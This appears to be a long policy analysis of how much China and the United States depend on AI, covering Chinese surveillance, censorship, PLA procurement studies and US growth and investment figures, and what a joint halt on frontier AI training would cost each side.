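Many Chinese cities have a "city brain", a control centre that combines data from cameras, sensors and public services. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district tracks 150 indicators, including emergency calls and rubbish violations. Baidu built the AI platform for one of Pudong's towns. The platform was designed to spot illegal parking and raise an alarm when crowds gather. In Fuyang, a city in Anhui, cameras detect unlicensed street vendors, a loudspeaker plays a message requesting that they move, and the system sends an officer if they stay. Inspectors could do this kind of work on foot, as they used to.

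Police would find it harder to do without AI. Pudong's system had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. If one officer could watch 20 screens, watching them all would take 14,500 officers at a time, or about 60,000 with shifts. Police never had that many officers, so before AI they left most streets unwatched. During the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, the authorities traced and visited even people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Hangzhou's city brain and many police bureaus added DeepSeek in 2025, often to dispatch officers and analyse data, but Ryan and colleagues think these uses of generative AI are still at an early stage.

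Internet companies do most of the online censorship, because the law makes them responsible for what users post. AI scans posts and deletes banned material within seconds, and people review the doubtful cases. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also sell their censorship software to smaller companies, and Baidu's version runs on its Ernie models. If the software failed, human reviewers could not read everything, but platforms could hold posts until someone had checked them, or close their comment sections. The Party would keep control, though posts would take much longer to appear.

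China has an AI weather system for disaster warning, MAZU, which it also promotes abroad, according to People's Daily Online's *Uncovering the 'AI Plus' initiative* (2026). Shenzhen's weather bureau has worked with Huawei on a regional forecasting model. Forecasters could return to conventional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere, but might lose some speed or local detail. Even a small loss could be serious if it delayed an evacuation.

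### What the leadership would refuse to lose

China may depend on AI more for political control than for office efficiency. Staff at a permit office that loses its AI for a month can work overtime to clear the backlog, but a day of failed censorship during a protest can't be undone, because millions of people will already have seen the material. Ryan and colleagues argue that controlling information helps the Party keep its monopoly on power without costlier and more destabilising kinds of coercion. Leaders who believe this would not decide whether to keep a monitoring system based on its budget, and they might reject any agreement that threatened to take it away, however large the benefits.

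But a basic halt would leave these systems running, so it would matter mainly for those that need stronger models than the ones already installed. The cameras mostly don't need them. Reliable face recognition was in wide commercial use before the generative AI boom, and the main difficulty now is combining data from different departments and acting on it in time. Better general models might help with that, but so would better databases and officials willing to share them.

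Censors could still gain from stronger models. Current software struggles with satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive, which is why companies still advertise for human reviewers. DeepSeek and most other commercial models also cannot monitor Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages well enough, so the state is paying for specialised models.

A halt might not prevent even that. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. Training an existing model of 70 billion parameters on another 10 billion tokens of Tibetan and Uyghur would therefore take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow 25 times as much for an existing model. A joint halt would also deny stronger models to people trying to evade the censors, although they would keep inventing new slang.

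| Work | Suppliers or models named | What stronger models might add | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and enquiries | DeepSeek, local systems | Handling whole cases with less help | In use |
| Courts and prosecutors | iFlyTek, DeepSeek | Better drafts and legal reasoning | In use |
| City management | Baidu, DeepSeek | Better use of combined data | In use |
| Policing | iFlyTek, DeepSeek | Faster analysis of suspects and crowds | In use, probably higher |
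| Online censorship | Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance | Satire, coded speech, minority languages | In use, probably higher |
| Disaster warning | MAZU, Huawei | Little, if specialised weather models improve | Announced |

Policing and censorship probably deserve a higher grade, but nobody has published what happens when those systems stop. Weather warning gets the lowest grade only because the public accounts don't say which offices use the AI or how long they have used it.

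Inspection could be a bigger obstacle to a halt than the lack of stronger models. A large city brain or police data centre could easily have enough chips to fall under the draft agreement's inspection rules, and some of the inspectors would be American. Beijing might accept a freeze on new models but refuse to let Americans into the buildings where it processes surveillance data. Negotiators would then have to find a way to check the chips without seeing the data. A later halt that also controlled the running of models would be much harder for the Party to accept.

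Under the October 2025 guidelines, offices should also keep updating their foundation models, the general-purpose models their systems run on, so officials evidently expect progress to continue. That expectation rates only as "announced", because no office has shown that it would fail if it kept using last year's model.

### Unrest as a reason to slow down

AI could also threaten the order that these systems protect. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that spreading AI quickly could disrupt society faster than the government can respond. The greatest near-term danger is to graduates with good science and engineering degrees. Students work hard for China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, on the promise of a good career, but one who enters university at 18 may find the whole field changed by 22. If many such graduates could not find jobs, the leadership would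 face the kind of discontent it fears. Singer also considers how the AI+ plan could fall short, such as through a lack of money, but treats succeeding too well as the harder problem.

There are some early signs of this. Sheehan reports protests by taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless taxis, and rumours that the NDRC had commissioned a major study of AI and unemployment. One series of protests by drivers is thin evidence of a national crisis among graduates, but the Party does not need to be sure of a crisis before acting. In 2025 the authorities already made technology companies disable AI functions across the country during the four-day gaokao to prevent cheating. This shows that Beijing can order such a shutdown and that companies will obey, though it was a very small test of withdrawal because everyone knew the functions would soon return.

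Singer's argument gives Beijing a reason to slow the use of AI, but not necessarily to join a halt. Wuhan could limit driverless taxis without an agreement with the United States. Under a basic halt, companies could still replace drivers and junior programmers with the models they already had. A halt would help mainly with the jobs that only stronger models could take, by giving universities and employers more time to adjust. Unrest could also increase some uses of AI, since a leadership that feared angry graduates might slow its adoption in offices but buy more of it for the police.

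### How to check whether an office relies on its AI

Local governments often publish what they would like to buy. The Xiamen city government listed more than 100 possible uses of AI, mostly for tasks such as finding errors in paperwork, with a contact for each. Shenzhen's list is organised by department and includes an advice service for about 500,000 people involved in labour disputes. These entries count only as "announced". The next step is to search procurement sites for a tender and a signed contract, note the supplier, model, price and duration, and find the matching line in the department's budget. A yearly service fee is better evidence of reliance than a single purchase of hardware. The October 2025 guidelines encourage offices to explore paying suppliers according to use, so future bills may show how much offices use the AI.

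Renewals show whether an office still wanted a system after the publicity faded. An iFlyTek subsidiary was still maintaining Shanghai's 206 System in August 2025, six years after its launch. Jiangsu's prosecutors had a "case management robot" by 2016, and in December 2024 the province invited bids to upgrade their case-handling system. Both are stronger signs of lasting use than anything from the DeepSeek rush. Even so, an office may renew a contract because it has good relations with the supplier. Zhao found that such relations were the main advantage in selling all-in-one machines.

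Staff cuts show whether an office can still do the work without AI. Useful records include job advertisements, lists of abolished posts and the number of operators specified in a hotline contract. Some cuts may result from a lack of money rather than from AI, because some local governments are so short of funds that they have stopped paying employees on time. An office that cut its clerks to save money may still come to rely on a chatbot, and it could not afford to rehire them.

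The best evidence would come from outages. A researcher can search local notices and complaint boards for a system's name together with 系统故障 ("system fault") or 暂停服务 ("service suspended"), then record how long the system was down, what stopped and how staff coped. Thome found no reports of widespread failures in March 2025, but most of the DeepSeek systems were then only weeks old, and officials have little reason to publicise breakdowns. A whole tax website may go down for reasons unrelated to AI, so the most useful case would be one in which only the chatbot failed. If the tax bureau's queues then grew much longer, the chatbot would rate as "relied on".

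## Measure military reliance and military-civil fusion

Most public knowledge of Chinese military AI comes from procurement notices. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertises many of the things it wants to buy and later names some of the winning bidders. These notices are good evidence of what officers want, but weak evidence of what their units use or could not fight without. Outsiders cannot look for outages either, as they can with a tax office's chatbot, because the PLA does not announce when its computer systems fail.

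### Fusion and "intelligentized" war

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of using civilian firms, universities and technology to modernise the military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made the policy central to defence. Xi wants the PLA to use technology from the whole economy, and wants civilian firms to compete for work that used to go to a few state conglomerates. Officials have used the phrase less often in public in recent years, but their goals have not changed, so a count of mentions would understate the policy's importance. *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (Ha, 2026) judges that China was probably improving its ability to mobilise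 civilian resources for military purposes.

"Intelligentized" warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI speeds up decisions and guides operations. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* that Chinese leaders see modernisation as a progression from machinery to networks and data, and then to AI. In PLA doctrine, information is the decisive element in war, and forces should paralyse an enemy by striking the weak points in its sensors, communications and command posts. To find and strike them, the PLA must combine data from satellites, ships, drones and radar faster than staff officers can, and much of the AI it asks for is meant to do this.

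### From tender to doctrine

The first record of a new military system is usually a tender, which shows that some unit wanted it. An award notice names the supplier and often the price. Procurement records contain little about what happens after the award, so evidence that troops have the system must come from other sources, such as sightings by foreign forces, maintenance contracts or accounts of exercises. Doctrine and training can show whether the PLA has changed how it fights to suit the system.

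On the four-grade scale, tenders and contracts count as "announced", and a system that a named force operates counts as "in use". An exercise that uses jamming to cut a unit off from the system could show whether the unit relies on it. If courses no longer teach officers to do the job by hand, that would suggest that the loss of this skill is hard to reverse.

The TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, is one of the few products in the procurement studies that outsiders can trace into military service. Its maker, Sichuan Tengden, was founded in 2016 by a former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute. The company sold the drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases in which a firm outside the state sector supplied the PLA with a complete military system.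 The drone is therefore "in use", but the flights do not show how much its AI does, since a pilot on the ground can also steer a drone.

Doctrine can be misleading because PLA theorists began writing about intelligentized war before the PLA had the tools for it. A text that predicts AI command posts is a plan, like the AI+ Opinions. Only a manual that assumes a particular system is already working would show that training had changed. Patents can also describe tools the PLA may not have. Recorded Future (2025) describes a patent application in which a state defence institute proposed training a military language model on material from spies, intercepted signals and satellites. Reuters reviewed patents and tenders of this kind but could not establish whether all the products existed, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

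### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, they examined the 338 that won two or more and sorted them by self-reported ownership. The table's two counts for state firms were calculated from the study's other figures.

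| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Contracts | Stated value | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | $242.9m | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4m | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8m | $170,048 |

A "nontraditional vendor" here is any company that does not describe itself as state-owned. These companies made up 72 per cent of the repeat winners and won the most contracts, but state firms received about 63 per cent of the stated contract value. The data can therefore be used to argue either that fusion has opened up the arms industry or that the old conglomerates still dominate, depending on whether one counts contracts or money. The state electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, more than any other state firm, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92.

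Some of the new suppliers are less independent than they seem. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and one for a decision-support system. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, which supplies AI to courts and prosecutors. That year, iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary to a group that included its own executives. Civilian universities also win military work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua won seven. East China Normal University, which is rated low risk in an Australian register of military links, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles perceive their surroundings.

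The sums are tiny by military standards. The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million over two years. If China spends $300 billion a year on its forces, towards the low end of McFaul and colleagues' "several hundred billion", that is less than 0.1 per cent of its military spending over that period. Another 767 notices give no value. If those contracts were on average ten times as large as the ones with stated values, the total would still be about $2.5 billion. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment than the United States does.

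The study's larger gap is that it could not include secret contracts. Firms that do well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only PLA work, so the public notices may over-represent small introductory jobs and miss the most important military AI altogether.

The data are also of little use for measuring growth. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16 per cent increase, but by their own counts it is 20 per cent. The total value rose by only 12.5 per cent, so the average contract became slightly smaller. *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's 2021 study, examined nearly 350 contracts from 2020, but it collected them differently, so using it to extend the trend back would be a mistake.

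Search methods can change the count several times over. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) found 1,617 tenders since 2020 by searching for two Chinese words that both roughly mean "smart". The CSET researchers found more than 9,000 requests from a period of only two years, because they used many more keywords, had a language model check the results, and included data collection and hardware that might run AI. They also left out medical systems. A new total can therefore be usefully compared with an old one only if the same team produced both in the same way.

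### What the PLA asked for, and how fast

Probasco and colleagues used those 9,000 requests, which also date from 2023 and 2024, to find out what the PLA wanted. They concentrated on command, intelligence, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and mostly left drones, chips and satellites for later studies. They did not count requests by type, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so their account shows the range of requests but not how common each type was.

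Many requests were for maritime software that could track ships by combining data from different sensors, recognise submarines from sonar, or predict the underwater temperatures that affect how sound travels. These would help the PLA find American submarines, which are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones. Other requests covered working out satellites' orbits, picking out camouflaged soldiers and assessing bomb damage. One requested system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

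The PLA also wanted systems to follow the news and predict unrest. It requested a system to collect video, sound and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, and a language model to monitor the internet for early signs of an outbreak like Covid. Much of the surveillance equipment was meant for guarding bases, and some was probably for watching the PLA's own soldiers. One unit wanted software that could search phones for signs of gambling.

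Suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, most budgets were small, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests were experiments and that the PLA expected little from any one of them. The deadlines suggest that the PLA mostly wanted suppliers to adapt existing technology, since few could develop a powerful new model in six months. A halt on frontier training would not affect most of that work.

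Nobody outside the PLA knows how many of these experiments succeeded. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not give the share that led to a contract, because one project can generate several documents before anyone wins it, and part of the award data for early 2023 is missing. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because the documents are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check how the team interpreted the requests.

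### DeepSeek and the notices of 2026

The Jamestown Foundation's autumn 2025 study *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months in which the PLA requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest winners was 100 Trust, a company in Shanxi province that sells servers with Huawei chips. Its military contracts are worth tens of millions of yuan and are all for hardware. They show that the PLA bought machines that could run DeepSeek, but not that anyone uses them much.

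The Jamestown Foundation compares its dozens of documents with the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement platform posts each day. At that rate, the platform would post as many notices in five weeks as Datenna holds for more than five years, so the two figures must measure different things. Other AI requests are a better comparison. CSET's total averages roughly 2,300 every six months, so 60 requests for DeepSeek would be less than 3 per cent of them. Reuters saw a dozen 2025 tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders the Jamestown Foundation had found, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*.

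Jamestown also looked at the police, mainly through articles in Chinese policing journals. Most of the uses it found were pilots, such as writing incident reports and combining case files. It says local police still depend heavily on manpower and use DeepSeek mostly for drafting. Its source is a 2024 book by the political scientist Minxin Pei, which came out before the DeepSeek rush and so can support only the point about manpower.

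Nobody has yet published a full count of notices for 2026, but individual ones show that the PLA is still interested in using Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes military notices cited in a November report on Chinese AI models by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In January the PLA sought servers for a command system that would support development work with Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet connection, where they would help to write software and build agents. In July it sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records and clinical decisions, though CSET's count would have excluded that notice because it was for a medical system.

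Another July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where soldiers practise attacking and defending computers. Its requirements included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports the same phrases in a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui. The two notices could be for different stages of one project, in which case a count of tenders would include that project twice.

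American politicians sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote that DeepSeek is "now integrated" into PLA systems. The notices show that units have asked suppliers to integrate it, but the joint report identified no live operation in which the PLA had used it. The evidence from the arms industry is somewhat better. A senior engineer at the Shenyang institute that designs Chinese fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research, which meets the test for "in use" in that office.

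The Pentagon's latest annual report on Chinese military power, released on 23 December 2025, says Beijing has been catching up with the United States in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). This finding mainly describes what Chinese laboratories can build, not what soldiers use. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, stresses the Pentagon's finding that the PLA is still progressing towards its 2027 goals, including the ability to fight over Taiwan, despite extensive purges of its leadership. Forces that have to be ready in 2027 must rely mostly on models that already exist or will very soon, so a halt signed after that would not remove the AI they had planned to use.

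### Doubts inside the PLA

Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful these models are. Some of those cited by Jamestown praise DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and runs on Huawei chips, which China can make itself. Others, at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy, warn that DeepSeek's R1 is far too large for small unmanned vehicles. They consider V3 more suitable, but say it reasons less well and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The full versions of R1 and V3 both have 671 billion parameters and neither would fit on a small drone, so the researchers may have had smaller derivatives in mind.

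Other defence institutes found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce on a poor network, and that tests had used too few cases to be reliable. These faults are serious in a weapon because an enemy will try to disrupt the network. Some analysts also worry that commanders could not explain or control a model's decisions, or that an enemy might tamper with open-source software. Even institutions that favour DeepSeek want it to pass military tests and leave people in charge.

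The PLA also lacks data. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises an article by the same CSET researchers, says the PLA is missing many of the datasets needed to train military AI, such as classified images of weapons and the signals that different radars emit. It also has little recent combat experience from which to collect data. Better general models would not solve this, because they can't be trained on radar signals that nobody has recorded.

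The PLA is more likely to depend on AI because China's leaders don't fully trust their officers to make good decisions in a fast-moving war, and they hope that AI can make up for inexperience. The PLA may therefore let the software decide, where an army with confident officers could treat it as a second opinion, and its officers would then get less practice. After a few years of this, the PLA might find it hard to go back to having officers decide, even if the software had never been very good. None of the procurement studies shows that this has happened.

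### Which uses need frontier models

Most of the AI systems the PLA wants do not need the strongest general-purpose models. A drone has to recognise a tank quickly, on a small chip, with no connection to a data centre. Tracking ships requires good satellite images and software trained to recognise hulls and wakes. Finding submarines depends heavily on sensors in the right places and years of ocean measurements. The PLA could keep improving such systems during a basic halt, because training them usually takes far less computation than the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict.

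Small military models can still benefit from frontier models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which military researchers trained their own systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation. The resulting models are small enough to run locally, according to TechRadar. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of such output takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the amount that would require approval. Military researchers could therefore keep distilling existing frontier models during a halt, but no better ones would become available.

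Cyber operations have the most to gain from stronger models, because a model that finds a weakness others have missed can open a previously secure network. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says an American developer found that the Chinese company Zhipu's latest model could build complete attacks on its own. That put it roughly level with Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Zhipu has published the model's parameters, so the PLA could keep using it whatever the two governments signed. It would become less useful as defenders fixed the flaws it could find, but defenders would have no stronger models to help them during a joint halt.

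Decision aids may also need frontier models if they are to weigh politics, logistics and enemy intentions together. PLA researchers have some of their strongest doubts about this use of AI, and it is also where better models might do the most to resolve their doubts. The PLA's largest loss from a halt could therefore be trustworthy decision aids, which it does not yet have.

| Use | What it mostly runs on | Likely loss in a basic halt | Grade |
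|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance drones | Small vision and control models | Little | In use |
| Drone swarms | Small models, perhaps with a larger one giving orders | Some, in coordination | Announced |
| Tracking ships and submarines | Specialised models and sensor data | Little | Announced |
| Base security | Face and vehicle recognition | Almost none | Announced |
| Translation and medical records | Existing open-weight models | Little | Announced |
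| Deepfakes and propaganda | Existing image, voice and language models | Some | Announced |
| War games and simulation | Specialised software, some language models | Some | In use |
| Command decisions | Large general models | Large, if commanders would trust them | Announced |
| Cyber operations | The strongest models available | Large | Announced |

The Decoder reports that PLA officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and enemy behaviour, so war games get the higher grade. The other grades may well be too low because of secrecy.

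### How fusion complicates a halt

Military-civil fusion makes it hard to separate China's military losses from its commercial ones. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. They conclude that slowing these laboratories would also slow the PLA, and argue on that basis for limiting chip sales to China. By the same reasoning, Chinese generals would have grounds to oppose a halt at DeepSeek or Moonshot, even though neither is an arms company, and Washington would gain more from one. The generals' case would be weaker if American laboratories stopped at the same time, because the PLA would then give up future strength without necessarily falling further behind.

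Banning military contracts with AI laboratories would not solve this, because the PLA can download an open-weight model and have another company install it. The developer may never have contact with the military. Closer links may also exist. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not report what the visitors discussed.

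A more practical problem is that the military may share computers with civilian users. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, enough to occupy a machine with 10,000 processor cores for about six weeks. It also required the supplier to be able to offer Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. The same centre might also serve weather forecasters and car makers. As with police data centres, Beijing would be very unlikely to let American inspectors examine the military work, and shutting down the centre because of that work would stop the civilian work too. China could move military work out of declared centres, but it would have to pay for separate machines and persuade the United States that they were harmless.

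Whether military AI laboratories were harmless would depend mostly on how many chips they had. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to study radar and infrared signatures with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Sixteen is the largest group of these chips that the draft agreement would leave unregistered. A hidden military centre with 1,600 of them would need only about a week to reach the limit for training a new model. An agreement could tolerate many small military laboratories, but it would need a way to find or rule out large secret ones.

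Universities also do both civilian and military work. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reports that a university with deep military ties bought advanced chips in October 2026. Students and weapons researchers might be using the same cluster, and inspectors could not tell from the institution's name which programs were running.

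The PLA may also have to compete with civilians for chips. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) cites a US congressional commission's report in November that the PLA was seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons because Chinese ones still lag. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the PLA does not need American chips and, for security reasons, could not rely on them. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but many other notices required Chinese technology, and they could not tell how many American chips the PLA actually uses. If a halt capped chip production, Beijing would have to divide a limited supply between its forces and its companies. The PLA would probably get what it asked for, leaving civilian users with much of the shortage.

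## Take the same readings for the United States

The best-known American figure on AI dependence is that GDP, excluding information-processing equipment and software, grew by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025. CSIS uses it to show how much American growth depends on hopes for frontier AI. Comparing this figure with China's 70 and 90 per cent targets means comparing a result with a plan, and the result is easy to misread. A fair comparison needs American figures for growth, investment, use by firms and people, and use by the state, which are the areas the Chinese evidence covers.

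### Growth and the dispute over imports

The 0.1 per cent comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He found that this equipment and software made up 4 per cent of US GDP in those six months but 92 per cent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He added that without the boom, growth would probably not have been close to zero, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other sectors grow. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, says that the boom also takes workers away from other projects, leaving businesses in several parts of the country short of construction workers.

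Imports are a bigger problem for the 92 per cent figure. Suppose an American company spends $100 million on servers, and $80 million of that goes to factories in Taiwan. The national accounts add $100 million to investment and subtract $80 million as imports, so GDP rises by $20 million. Furman counts the whole $100 million as technology's contribution, which makes the rest of the economy look $80 million weaker than it was. At the other extreme, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

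The closest match for 2026 is Knightley (2026), *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, from the Dutch bank ING. Knightley found that information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction accounted for 50.2 per cent of growth over the year to the second quarter. When Knightley counted only computers, software and data centres and deducted net imports, the share fell to 36 per cent.

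The official accounts can still give a more alarming number if all investment in business equipment and intellectual property is counted as AI. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA (2026), first estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 2.0 per cent. Business equipment contributed 0.88 points and intellectual property 0.70, which leaves 0.4 points for everything else. But those categories also include lorries, machine tools and drug research, and imports subtracted 2.62 points in the same quarter. The two categories added 1.3 points in the second quarter, according to the early figures that Haver Analytics used.

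*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tries to isolate AI more carefully. It adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the economists' estimate that AI contributed 0.73 of the 2.1 percentage points of GDP growth in the first quarter, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts.

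Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes for the blog Econbrowser, gets a much lower figure. His post *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) compares technology investment with computer and chip imports and finds that they roughly cancel out in most of the recent quarters, but not in the second quarter of 2026. They cancelled out again in the third quarter, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Part of the gap is probably because Chinn deducts all these imports, while Knightley first subtracts American exports of similar goods from them.

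| Estimate | Period | Treatment of imports | AI or technology's share of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Fortune | January–June 2025 | Not deducted | 92% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Gizmodo | 2025 | Deducted | About zero |
| Fed economists, in Axios | First quarter of 2026 | Net imports of computers and parts deducted | 35% |
| Knightley, broad measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Not deducted | 50% |
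| Knightley, narrow measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Net imports deducted | 36% |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | All computer and chip imports deducted | About zero |

Lu Zhe's estimate for China of 0.3 points a year also allows for imports. It is less than half the Fed economists' figure for the first quarter but more than Chinn's for the third. We can't say with any confidence from this evidence which country owes more of its recent growth to AI.

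None of these sums shows what a halt would cost, because they divide up past growth without estimating what growth would have been otherwise. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates this with a model of the US economy that Fed staff have used since 1996. Furman starts with spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that three quarters of it went on imports and that the Fed raised interest rates in response to the extra demand. In the model, the build-out has made GDP only 0.3 per cent larger than it would have been. With the rise in share prices included, GDP is 0.6 per cent larger and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower.

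If the boom ended, running the model backwards gives a rough estimate that growth would be half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. A basic halt would leave some of the boom's spending in place. However, a real bust can be worse than a boom in reverse if lenders panic or indebted companies fail together.

### Investment, debt and share prices

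Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. In February, the investment firm Apollo expected the largest cloud companies alone to spend $646 billion in 2026, about 2 per cent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Neither total covers only AI spending. Furman's includes ordinary office computers, and Soto and colleagues note that the cloud companies' totals include other capital spending but omit much of the data-centre space they lease.

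Rhodium's forecast of 932 billion yuan for Chinese AI infrastructure in 2026 is about 0.7 per cent of China's GDP. As a share of GDP, the United States is therefore spending about twice as much as China if we count only Furman's spending above trend, and nearly four times as much if we count all of it. The gap is wider as a share of investment, because China invests so much in other things. The American build-out is roughly 13 per cent of the country's private investment, while AI infrastructure is 1.7 per cent of all investment in China. American spending has also produced a large lead in capacity. The Wire China reported in February 2026 that the United States had three quarters of the world's computing power.

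It is harder to tell how quickly American builders could find other work. By Furman's figures, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 per cent over the past year after adjusting for building costs, so a builder who lost a data-centre contract might have few alternatives. But the AI boom may have caused some of that weakness. Baker reports a common view that AI spending accounts for most of the past year's one-percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates, though Baker is not sure it is right. If it is, a halt would make borrowing cheaper, and some offices, factories and houses that nobody is building now would become worth building.

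Companies are also paying for less of this from their own cash. In July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Tesla both reported rapid revenue growth but negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on operations and investment than they took in. Yicai reported that America's seven largest technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value that day, ten times DeepSeek's valuation a month later. In November the Bank of England warned about AI borrowing. These debts would still fall due during a halt. So far, though, the American evidence rates only as "in use", because it does not show how a delay would affect the borrowers.

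Share prices affect far more Americans than data-centre contracts do. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Over roughly the same period, households' financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion, according to Knightley, and richer people have been spending some of the gains. Baker notes that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, although total wages had risen by 0.6 per cent after inflation over the past year.

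Estimates of how much spending depends on these gains vary. Knightley assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, since the richest fifth hold most of it and spend little of what they gain. That comes to $144 billion a year, or 0.44 per cent of GDP, but Knightley overstates AI's contribution by crediting it with the entire rise in household assets. Chinn calculates that if real household wealth stopped growing for a year, GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower. A fall of around 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index between June and December 2026 would have been enough to cause that. The effect is larger than in Furman's model, partly because Chinn's simple calculation leaves out possible interest rate cuts by the Fed.

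A halt could therefore cost the United States more through share prices than through cancelled construction. The share-price losses would also come sooner, since investors can sell on the day of the announcement while builders finish work already under way. Their size would depend on how much of today's prices reflects future models rather than sales of existing ones, which nobody can tell from a share price. Capital Economics already doubts, in *AI now a key driver of growth*, that American technology companies can sustain the exceptional earnings that investors expect. If prices fell for that reason before an agreement, a halt would cost less, as in China.

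Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. While it was private, a halt would have hurt mainly its founders, staff and a small group of investors. Now pension funds and ordinary savers can own shares too, so more voters may have a direct interest in its next model. The listing should also make the cost of a halt easier to observe. If serious talks began, the fall in the share price would show roughly what investors had expected future models to earn, though it would also reflect fears about the wider market.

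### Use by firms and people

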